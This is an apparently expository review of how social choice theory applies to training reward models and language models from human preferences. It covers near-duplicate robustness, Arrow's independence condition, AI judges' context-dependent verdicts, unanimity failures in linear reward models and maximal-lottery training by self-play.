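| One extra copy of blue | 9 | 8.5 | Red |
| Two extra copies of blue | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| Three extra copies of blue | 13 | 13.5 | Blue |
| Three extra copies of red | 14.5 | 15 | Blue |
| Three extra copies of green | 22 | 15 | Red |

Adding three copies of blue changes the learned winner from red to blue, and so does adding three copies of red. Blue gains 3 points from each copy of red, while red gains 2.5. A copy in a pool of pairs helps whichever responses do well against it, whereas a copy in a list takes votes from the response it duplicates.

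Halpern and colleagues explain why near-duplicates are so common in this field. A language model tends to give the same few answers to a prompt, and each can appear in many forms, with the explanation reordered or the wording changed. The number of versions of an answer in the pool depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, which has little to do with anyone's preferences. Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to deal with.

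### A definition of robustness

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced *independence of clones*, a voting criterion for the exact version of this problem. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate in between. Roughly, the criterion requires that adding or removing clones not change whether one of them wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins.

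Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted this to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses are close together. Let $r$ be the scores learned from a set of responses, and $r'$ the scores learned after adding a response $x'$ close to an existing one, $x$. A training method is robust to near-duplicates if, for every $\delta > 0$, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon$,

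$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing response } z.$$

The definition requires a sufficiently close copy to get nearly the same score as the original and barely change any other score. This is stricter than Tideman's condition, which concerns only the winner. The definition applies when the data accurately reflect how often people prefer each response to each other one. When data are sparse, comparisons involving a copy could contain real information about the original, so the scores should change.

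Standard training fails this test even when the copy is exact. The proof uses a population with three groups, and the paper's case study gives them tastes in descriptions of Paris:

- 40 per cent like romance best, then art, then food.
- 30 per cent like food best, then romance, then art.
- 30 per cent like art best, then food, then romance.

In the proof, each person's choices are a little noisy, as under the Bradley–Terry model. The average win rates against all three topics add up to 1.59 for romance, 1.50 for art and 1.41 for food, so a standard reward model scores romance highest. If an exact copy of the food response is added, each topic's win rate against food counts twice. Art beats food 64 per cent of the time and romance beats it only 45 per cent of the time, so the totals become 2.14 for art, 2.04 for romance and 1.91 for food, and art now scores highest.

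### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving crowded responses less weight. They imagine a space $\mathcal{S}$ that contains all possible responses. The weight $w(y)$ of a response in the data is the share of that space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x} w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

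In the paper's example, the space is a square, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The two at opposite corners have weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them has 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate a tenth of a side away from one of the opposite corners reduces the original response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two responses lose a little. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the combined weight and the other two weights change. Procaccia and colleagues proved that training with this loss is robust to near-duplicates, provided that people's opinions change gradually across the space.

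The first part of the formula is the standard loss with $w$ in place of the comparison pool's probabilities $q$. The reward model therefore still ranks responses by a Borda score, but this score measures how often people prefer a response to others drawn evenly from the space $\mathcal{S}$. The second part is the penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the Borda order because it uses the same weights.

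If the three colours occupy equal regions of the space, blue and its copies share a third of the weight, and red stays ahead no matter how many copies there are. But blue would win if green's region were less than a fifth of the total. Reweighting removes the influence of how many versions of each answer are in the pool, but opinions about green still count after green is banned, so the method violates Arrow's IIA.

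Weighting the loss also changes which responses the score reflects. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss on every possible response, assuming people's opinions of each unseen response match their opinions of the nearest one in the data. This brings reward-model training closer to Sen's broad Borda rule.

### The Paris experiment

The case study used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and to simulate annotators from the three groups. The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew each description's topic at random from those three. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which roughly duplicates food.

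A standard reward model gave romance the highest average score when trained on the first dataset and art the highest when trained on the second, as in the proof. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets.

The study shows that the problem can persist under some of the messy conditions found in real data. The responses were all different, most appeared in only one comparison, and the reward models had to generalise from one response to another. The study doesn't show that the problem is common, because the researchers took the population from their proof, including its circular majorities, and told the language model which topic to write about. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such distinct categories.

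### Deciding what counts as similar

To apply the method to text, developers need to choose an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents a text's content), a measure of distance, and the space $\mathcal{S}$. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. Developers no longer have to find the duplicates, but they have to specify when two responses count as close.

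This is difficult because responses can look alike and still divide people. "You can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler" differs from the opposite advice by one short word. If the embedding puts the two sentences close together, the assumption that opinions change gradually fails, and the method treats a real disagreement as a difference in wording. An embedding that is very sensitive to style could cause the reverse error, giving every polite variant of the reminder its own share of the weight.

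The space $\mathcal{S}$ also affects the weights. In the Paris study, $\mathcal{S}$ was a cube in embedding space, and the other choices the researchers tried gave similar results. Most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to text that anyone would write, so a response's weight may partly reflect how much empty space surrounds it.

Halpern and colleagues note that avoiding scores altogether doesn't solve the problem, because maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies of a response but can still change when a copy is only approximate.

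### When the judgement itself changes

In the examples so far, annotators' opinions were fixed, and the problems came only from combining them. In the Oppenheimer experiment, annotators preferred GPT-4's answers as often with four responses as with two, but the reward model inferred the wrong preferences from their choices. Seeing a third response may also change what a person thinks of the other two. No aggregation rule can undo this, because its inputs have already changed. Arrow's IIA doesn't rule out such changes, because it only restricts what a rule does with the preferences it receives.

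Measuring such effects requires knowing how often people change their verdicts for no apparent reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to rejudge pairs of responses without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. So if people reversed a third of their verdicts when shown a third response, that alone would not be evidence that the third response mattered. The sample is small, and participants could also rate two responses as about the same, but much of the work on judges lacks a comparison of this kind.

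*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports high inconsistency among human annotators. Different people judged the two orders of each pair so that nobody could rely on memory, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators don't notice when their stated preferences are swapped, and the usual measures of a reward model's quality don't reveal the resulting unstable labels.

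Most direct tests of whether a third response changes the order of two others use AI judges. AI judges matter in their own right because developers often use language models in place of human annotators. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. The prompts and responses came from the public dataset UltraFeedback.

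| Judge | Reversals, third response shown last | Reversals, third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The two responses being compared were listed in the same order each time, so a simple preference for whichever came first can't explain the reversals. The larger model reversed its preference less often, but still did so. Position does matter, though, because replacing the first response in the list caused up to twice as many reversals as replacing the last. The researchers don't report how often a model reverses its preference when it ranks the same three responses twice, so some of these reversals may be noise.

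The same judges were sometimes inconsistent when comparing pairs. The smaller model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8 per cent of samples, and the larger one did so in 7.6 per cent. A single judge can therefore produce the kind of cycle that Condorcet found in group preferences.

### A larger test on labels

The most careful measurement used labels rather than responses. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. A typical task was to decide what a bank's customer was asking about. They first offered Jev the correct label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third label and measured how the odds between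 the first two changed. They repeated every question so they could subtract random variation.

Every kind of added label shifted the odds. On items where both original labels were plausible, the odds typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the added label. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, shifted them by a factor of about 1.2. The shifts grew as the list got longer, reaching a factor of roughly 2.7 at 255 options.

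The researchers also repeated the "cat" and "feline" test by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's probability fell from 66 per cent to 64. It would have fallen to 49 under Luce's condition, and stayed at 66 if Jev had treated the paraphrase as a perfect substitute, so Jev behaved much more like the dog and cat lovers than like the standard formula. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the wrong labels' combined probability rather than half, so Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent.

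A smaller model called Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities, much as the formula for lists does with reward-model scores. Adding a label hardly changed its odds between the original two, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label took probability from the correct one. As the list grew from 2 options to 255, most of them unrelated to banking or the other topics at hand, its accuracy on the difficult items fell from 75 to 58 per cent, while Jev's fell from 73 to 63. Stable odds are therefore not a sufficient reason for a developer to score options separately, because the same method lets near-duplicates of a wrong option reduce the probability of the correct one.

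*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the same instability in models that answer survey questions. In its example, removing the answer "not at all important" from a question about family might lower the probability of "very important" from 84 to 75 per cent and raise that of "not very important" from 7 to 15 per cent, even though the removed answer had almost no probability.

People's choices also depend on the list. Rajput and colleagues describe findings from psychology and marketing research that people are more likely to choose an option when the list includes a clearly worse version of it, and that they tend to favour compromises. An annotator might therefore like the formal letter better when advice to withhold rent appears beside it. The annotator's own judgement would then have changed, which is different from deliberately holding that the fair response depends on which others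 are available. A developer who sees only the labels could not tell the two apart.

### Rating one response at a time

One remedy is to show judges a single response at a time and ask for a rating. Tripathi and colleagues compared this format with pairwise comparison, using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. For a set of real conversations, they recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its factual content, and asked the judges again.

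When the judges compared the responses directly, the rewritten one became the winner in about 35 per cent of cases. When they rated each response separately from 1 to 7, this happened in about 9 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model reversed its direct comparisons more often than the 3-billion-parameter one.

These reversals aren't all mistakes, since a more confident answer to an open question may be better. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the judges had to consider only whether a response followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both responses followed every instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. The ratings tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 per cent.

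Ratings are stable partly because they tend not to separate responses, which is a drawback when one response is better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges often gave the preferred response more than 8 out of 10 and the rejected one only slightly less. When the researchers asked for the same rating ten times, at least one in five answers differed from the judge's most common one. Ratings also bring back the problem of a common scale, because one person's 5 may be another person's 7.

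Rajput and colleagues compared asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label with giving it the whole list. With separate questions, adding labels made almost no difference to Jev's answers. But the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the one Jev chose from the full list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69 per cent for separate questions and 85 per cent for the list.

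## 2024 to 2026: How shared parameters let other responses overturn a unanimous preference

The Borda result may not hold when a reward model computes every score from the same parameters, because changing them to raise one response's score also changes the scores of others. This is another way that opinions about an unavailable response can affect the ranking of available ones. Those opinions can even cause the model to rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

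### Applying Arrow's theorem to reward models

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, made an early attempt to apply Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He treated annotators as voters and concluded that no single voting rule can align a model with everyone by democratic means. He recommended that companies publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups of users rather than for everyone.

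Arrow's theorem covers any rule for ranking a fixed list of three or more responses, but it leaves open which condition to give up. Ordinary training already gives up binary IIA, so nobody has to be a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening this condition as the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow.

Mishra also used a theorem of Sen's about individual rights, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimity while letting each of two people settle one choice of their own. In Mishra's example, a chatbot can call a political party fascist, call it not fascist, or say that the matter is complicated. Annotator A prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist", and has the right to settle the choice between "complicated" and "fascist". Annotator B prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist", and has the right to settle the choice between "not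 fascist" and "complicated". The theorem is correct, but this example doesn't illustrate it, because the answer "not fascist" respects both rights and there is no answer that both annotators like better. A conflict would arise if B had the same right but ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warned against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, and described how reward modelling differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In reward modelling, the possible responses are unlimited and each annotator compares only a few. An election has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)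 repeats this contrast and adds that the language model changes while developers are collecting the data.

Dai and Fleisig therefore separate the problem of combining people's preferences from that of generalising them to new responses. In their view, RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalising. They also restate unanimity to cover both problems. Their version requires that if everyone in the population would prefer one response to another, the preferred response should score higher, even if neither appeared in the training data. Standard training can fail a much weaker version, which covers only responses that every annotator has ranked.

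### Linear reward models

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models. In such a model, a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_y$ describes each response $y$. These numbers are the response's features, and its score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_y \rangle = \sum_j \theta_j\, x_{y,j}.$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for every response. A reward model has this form if developers freeze the language model inside it and train only the last layer. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator ranks responses using their own unobserved weights.

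Sharing weights lets the model score new responses, but it limits which rankings the model can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order. The other four orders are impossible, including both that put the middle response first.

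Ge and colleagues call a ranking "feasible" if some linear reward model can express it. This sense is unrelated to the feasible set, or menu, of responses that the assistant can give. A ranking can be "feasible" even if a company bans every response in it, and "infeasible" even if every response in it is on the menu.

Their theorem concerns training methods that choose the weights by minimising a loss. For each person and each pair of responses, the method computes $\ell(t)$, where $t$ is the score of the response the person likes less minus the score of the one they prefer. The theorem applies if $\ell$ can fall below $\ell(0)$ and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The logistic loss used in standard training and the common hinge loss both qualify. With any such loss, training can rank a response below one that everyone likes less. It can also violate pairwise majority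 consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can express that ranking. These failures occur even when everyone has ranked every response and all pairs are equally common, so more data would not help.

### A reversal with six responses

The proof uses six responses, each described by two features that could stand for firmness and legal detail in the boiler example. The letter, the reminder and the advice to withhold rent each have a near-duplicate that is slightly less firm. The reminder's near-duplicate also has slightly more legal detail.

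Two thirds of annotators like both features and give legal detail four times as much weight as firmness. The other third want less firmness and don't care about legal detail. The table shows how each group scores the responses and what a linear reward model learns from all 15 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Response | Firmness | Legal detail | Larger group | Smaller group | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
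| Withhold rent | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| Withhold rent, softer | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Letter | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Letter, softer | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| Reminder, reworded | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Reminder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Ge and colleagues print equal weights for the larger group, which would put the original reminder above the reworded one. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a wrong value and that correcting it saves the result. Weights of 1 and 4 give the ranking the proof needs.)

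Both groups prefer the reworded reminder to the original, the larger group for its legal detail and the smaller group for its softness. But training weights firmness at 0.42 and legal detail at only 0.09. The reworded reminder loses 0.042 for being softer and gains 0.004 for the extra detail, so it scores below the original.

The reason is easiest to see without the near-duplicates. Two thirds of annotators rank withholding rent above the letter and the letter above the reminder, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. The loss is lowest when the three scores are evenly spaced, about 0.47 apart. Withholding rent and the letter contain the same amount of legal detail, so the gap between them must come from firmness, which gets a weight of 0.47. The letter has one unit more of each feature than the reminder, but firmness already accounts for the whole gap, so legal detail gets a weight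 of zero. Adding the near-duplicates changes these weights only slightly.

The comparison between the two reminders pushes the weights in the right direction. But the reminders are so similar that widening the gap between their scores would take a large change in the weights, which would worsen the fit on other pairs.

If the developers leave both versions of the advice to withhold rent out of the comparisons and retrain on the other four responses, the reworded reminder scores about 0.60 higher than the original. Including that advice in the training data makes the reward model choose the reminder that every annotator likes less, even if the company has banned the advice.

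### Why this differs from the Borda effect

This reversal could not happen if training could set each response's score separately. A response that everyone prefers to another beats any third response at least as often as the other does, so it has the higher Borda score whatever is in the comparison pool. In the six-response example, annotators rank an average of 2.33 other responses below the reworded reminder and 1.33 below the original.

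The Borda order of the two reminders depends only on comparisons that include one of them. With shared weights, comparisons between the letter and withholding rent also affect the reminders, because they help determine the weight of firmness. The responses don't have to answer the same prompt, because Ge and colleagues treat each combination of a prompt and a response as an alternative. Annotators' views on how firmly to answer a question about a noisy neighbour could, in principle, reorder the replies about the boiler.

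The linear model can rank these six responses properly, since the larger group's weights put the reworded reminder above the original. Training chooses different weights because the larger group's weights make the gap between the letter and the reminder five times the gap between withholding rent and the letter, even though the same two-thirds majority supports both preferences.

### A rule based on majority contests

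Xiao and colleagues found that training on majority labels preserves unanimous preferences when each response's score can be set independently. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are linear, this training restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. No linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair.

The proof has five voters and nine responses, one of which beats each of the others in a majority vote. That response has such moderate features that no linear model can rank it first, so any linear model must rank another response above it. The majorities don't show whether any voter prefers that other response. Whichever response the rule ranks above the majority winner, Ge and colleagues construct five individual rankings that produce the same majorities and in which all five voters prefer the majority winner to it.

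Choosing a different loss function does not seem to be a general solution either. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses whose best fit for a whole population matches a chosen voting rule, so developers can choose the rule deliberately. But Ge and colleagues' theorem rules out a broad class of convex losses for linear models. They also found that unanimity fails for a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements and does not use a convex loss.

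Their alternative, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, uses the unanimous preferences as well as the majorities. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses in the order given by Copeland's rule and picks the first that a linear model can place there without changing the positions already filled or reversing any unanimous preference.

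This rule guarantees both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. A response that most people rank first comes first, and a winning response still wins if someone moves it higher in their ranking. Developers don't need everyone's complete ranking to apply the rule, only the majorities and the unanimous pairs, which they could estimate from a sample. The computation is manageable because the number of small optimisation problems grows with the square of the number of responses.

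On the six responses, the rule returns the larger group's ranking, and the smaller group has no influence. For this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, doubt that pairwise majority consistency is always desirable. When two groups disagree, the result switches from one group's preferences to the other's when their shares cross 50 per cent, and in many applications a compromise may be better.

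The rule has other drawbacks. It can give two groups the same collective ranking separately but a different one when they are combined. Like Copeland's rule, it violates Arrow's IIA, and it determines the order of responses but not the gaps between their scores. Ge and colleagues also assume that a linear model can express each annotator's ranking. If this is false, there may be no linear model that respects every unanimous preference, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule returns nothing when no such model exists.

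### Larger models and more even comparisons

Larger groups of annotators are less likely to be unanimous, so a guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected may rarely matter for them. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each used to rank the responses. Conitzer and colleagues had suggested treating principles as voters. If the guarantee failed in this case, a less helpful and more harmful response would get the higher score.

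Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how large the weights can grow. When voters disagree about a pair, widening the gap between its scores reduces the loss for one side and increases it for the other, which keeps the weights from growing indefinitely. Pairs whose features differ greatly, or in a common way, then have the most influence on how training sets the weights. If the weights are explicitly limited, the failure can occur even with one voter and three responses, so it does not require disagreement.

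They then considered more flexible reward models and proved that the problem remains for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three voters. Their construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The problem also remains for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

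These results show that for each model size, some set of responses causes a failure. They don't show that any one set causes failures in every model, and a model flexible enough to fit each response separately would return to the Borda order, which respects unanimity. The theorems also assume that the features are fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole reward model. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often large reward models reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

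Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. For linear models, they proved that a trained model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, provided at least two voters have different preferences. Each voter's loss then depends only on the overall size of the model's weights and on how closely their direction matches that of the voter's weights. If the model disagreed with a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards those of all the voters at once would reduce every voter's loss, so the model couldn't have been the best fit.

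The feature difference between the two reminders has length 0.11, while the difference between the original reminder and the advice to withhold rent has length 2.24. Rescaling every difference to the same length before computing the loss puts the reworded reminder ahead by about 0.03. But neither equal lengths nor evenly spread directions guarantee unanimity on their own. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

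Developers can easily adjust lengths, but to even out the directions they may have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones. They also have to decide what counts as even coverage. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the feature space provides a meaningful standard for this. Procaccia and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when weighting near-duplicates.

### What it costs to enforce the conditions

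Nasipuri and colleagues took the features and comparisons as given and measured how far a linear model has to bend to meet the conditions. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$, called slack, to each response's score:

$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_y \rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

The method finds the smallest total slack needed to order every unanimous pair correctly by a margin of at least $\eta$. It also follows the majority on each pair by at least the same margin, except where majorities form a cycle, in which case it drops enough of them to break the cycle. With $m$ responses, the total slack needed is at most about $\eta m^2/4$, and in some cases it is at least half that.

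Slack does not help with a new response, because nobody has calculated a correction for it. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part of the model for each pair it gets wrong, and developers then use only the linear part.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on real rankings from a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system. In that study, people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions, for a total of 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the linear part of each model reversed.

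| Training method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus a penalty for wrong pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The first column is the best evidence here that shared parameters cause reversals with real people's rankings, because free scores would never reverse a unanimous preference. The second column is harder to interpret because Borda's rule can go against majorities even with free scores.

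The new methods' advantage may also be smaller on unseen data, because the researchers counted reversals on the training pairs. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, a linear model has considerable freedom to fit those pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues proved that with that many features, a linear model can express any ranking of up to 769 statements, provided the statements' features have no special pattern.

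Enforcing these conditions protects unanimous preferences. It also makes the order of two responses independent of opinions about other responses, but only when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. If they do, the method has to drop some of them, and opinions about a banned response can determine which ones.

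## 2025: Choosing a distribution over responses instead of one winner

When majority preferences form a cycle, a method that ranks responses has to overrule one of the majorities or declare a tie. An assistant can instead give each of several responses some of the time. In 2025 several papers argued for training language models towards a mixture called the *maximal lottery*, which economists had studied since the 1960s. Its supporters present it as a way around Arrow's theorem.

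### Why scores cannot form a circle

Ana, Ben and Cleo prefer the reminder to the letter, the letter to withholding rent, and withholding rent to the reminder, each by two votes to one. A reward model's scores can't match all three majorities, because the reminder would have to score higher than itself.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority preference unless the majorities form a circle. Without circles, the majorities rank the responses, and any scores in that order agree with them. The result applies to every method of fitting scores, because it requires only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher score.

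Liu and colleagues also asked how common circles are. With three responses, about 6 per cent of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produce a circle. For longer lists, they assumed that annotators draw their rankings independently at random and that no response is more popular than another by more than a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, with at least three annotators, the probability that the list contains a circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the list grows. With $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three annotators, and almost as fast as $1/n$ for many.

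Annotators' opinions are correlated, so these rates are a poor guide to real data. If everyone's preferences ran along one scale from mild to firm, as in Black's result, an odd number of annotators would never produce a circle. Some circles are also harmless. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a circle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent support.

### The margin game

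The *majority margin* of response $y$ over response $z$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$:

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y).$$

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the margins of each row over each column are:

| | Reminder | Letter | Withhold rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Letter | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Withhold rent | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

We can treat this table as a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the row player wins the margin from the column player. Either player may choose at random. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ that at least breaks even, on average, against every other distribution $q$:

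$$\sum_{y}\sum_{z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } q.$$

At least one such distribution always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games. For a short list of responses, linear programming can find one quickly.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Blue has a margin of 0.2 over both red and green in the colour example. A lottery that picks blue with probability $b$ loses to "always blue" by $0.2\,(1-b)$ on average, so it avoids losing only when $b = 1$.

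In the circle above, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Against the reminder, the letter loses by 1/3 and withholding rent wins by 1/3, so the two cancel. If the majorities in a three-way circle are unequal, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier boiler example with seven people, the reminder beats the letter by 1/7, the letter beats withholding rent by 3/7, and withholding rent beats the reminder by 3/7. The lottery therefore gives the reminder and the letter 3/7 each and withholding rent 1/7.

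These probabilities differ from the shares of people who favour each response, which are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences, but they prove that, without ties, mixing occurs only if there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 per cent of people prefer the reminder and 49 per cent the letter, and these are the only options, the lottery always picks the reminder.

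### Training a language model towards the lottery

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a training method that approaches this mixture without a reward model. Developers instead train a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. It can represent a circle because it doesn't have to derive its three probabilities from three scores. The goal is a language model, or *policy*, $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

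$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is the maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random.

One way to train such a policy is self-play. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model compares every pair. A response's average win rate becomes its reward for that round, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely.

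This reward is a Borda score computed against the model's own current outputs, so the comparison pool changes as the model learns. In the colour example, red outranks blue only while green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A model that begins with equal shares will at first favour red. But green loses so often that its share soon drops below a fifth, and from then on blue has the highest win rate.

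In a circle, self-play can keep going round, because some other response beats whichever one the model currently favours. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes two remedies. One is to average the policies from all the rounds, and this average approximates the solution of the game. The other is Nash-MD, the algorithm from the original Nash learning paper, in which each update compares the policy's responses with those of a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Nash-MD also penalises both players for drifting from the starting model, so the quantity at stake becomes

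$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The latest policy then approaches the solution of this penalised game, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. The proof assumes that training can set each response's probability separately. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that sampling exactly from the blend is hard in practice, so developers have to approximate it.

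### The colour experiment

*Jackpot!* compares self-play with conventional training on the colour example. The experiment used three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, without instruction tuning. One became a reward model, another learned from that reward model's scores, and the third learned by self-play. The prompt asked for a favourite colour from a stated list. For each population, the dataset contained 2,048 comparisons, each recording which of two randomly drawn colours a randomly drawn person preferred.

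| Population | Conventional policy | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, blue preferred 3 to 2 | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Same people, with green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a circle | Always one arbitrary colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

Adding green therefore changed the conventional policy's answer from blue to red, as the Borda result predicts, while the self-play policy stayed with blue.

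The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple case. The alternatives were three colour words, and self-play took its win rates from counts in the data, so no preference model had to judge unfamiliar text. Training did not penalize either policy for drifting from the starting model. The researchers also made a tenth of each self-play batch a uniform sample of the three colours, so that training covered all of them. In a real application, the model would have to find good responses among countless possible texts.

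The paper says one response is unlikely to beat all the others and suggests aiming instead for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which each beats every response outside the group. Many summaries of the French Revolution might belong to such a group even if people disagree about which is best.

The comparison between two and three colours, which the paper presents as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), tests menu independence rather than Arrow's IIA, because only the menu changed. It was also an easy test for the maximal lottery, because a Condorcet winner remains the winner whichever other responses we remove or add back.

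### In what sense the lottery meets Arrow's conditions

*Jackpot!* calls maximal lotteries the only probabilistic voting system that avoids Arrow's impossibility. This claim rests on a theorem in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017). The theorem changes Arrow's problem by comparing lotteries over the alternatives and allowing collective preferences between those lotteries to be cyclic.

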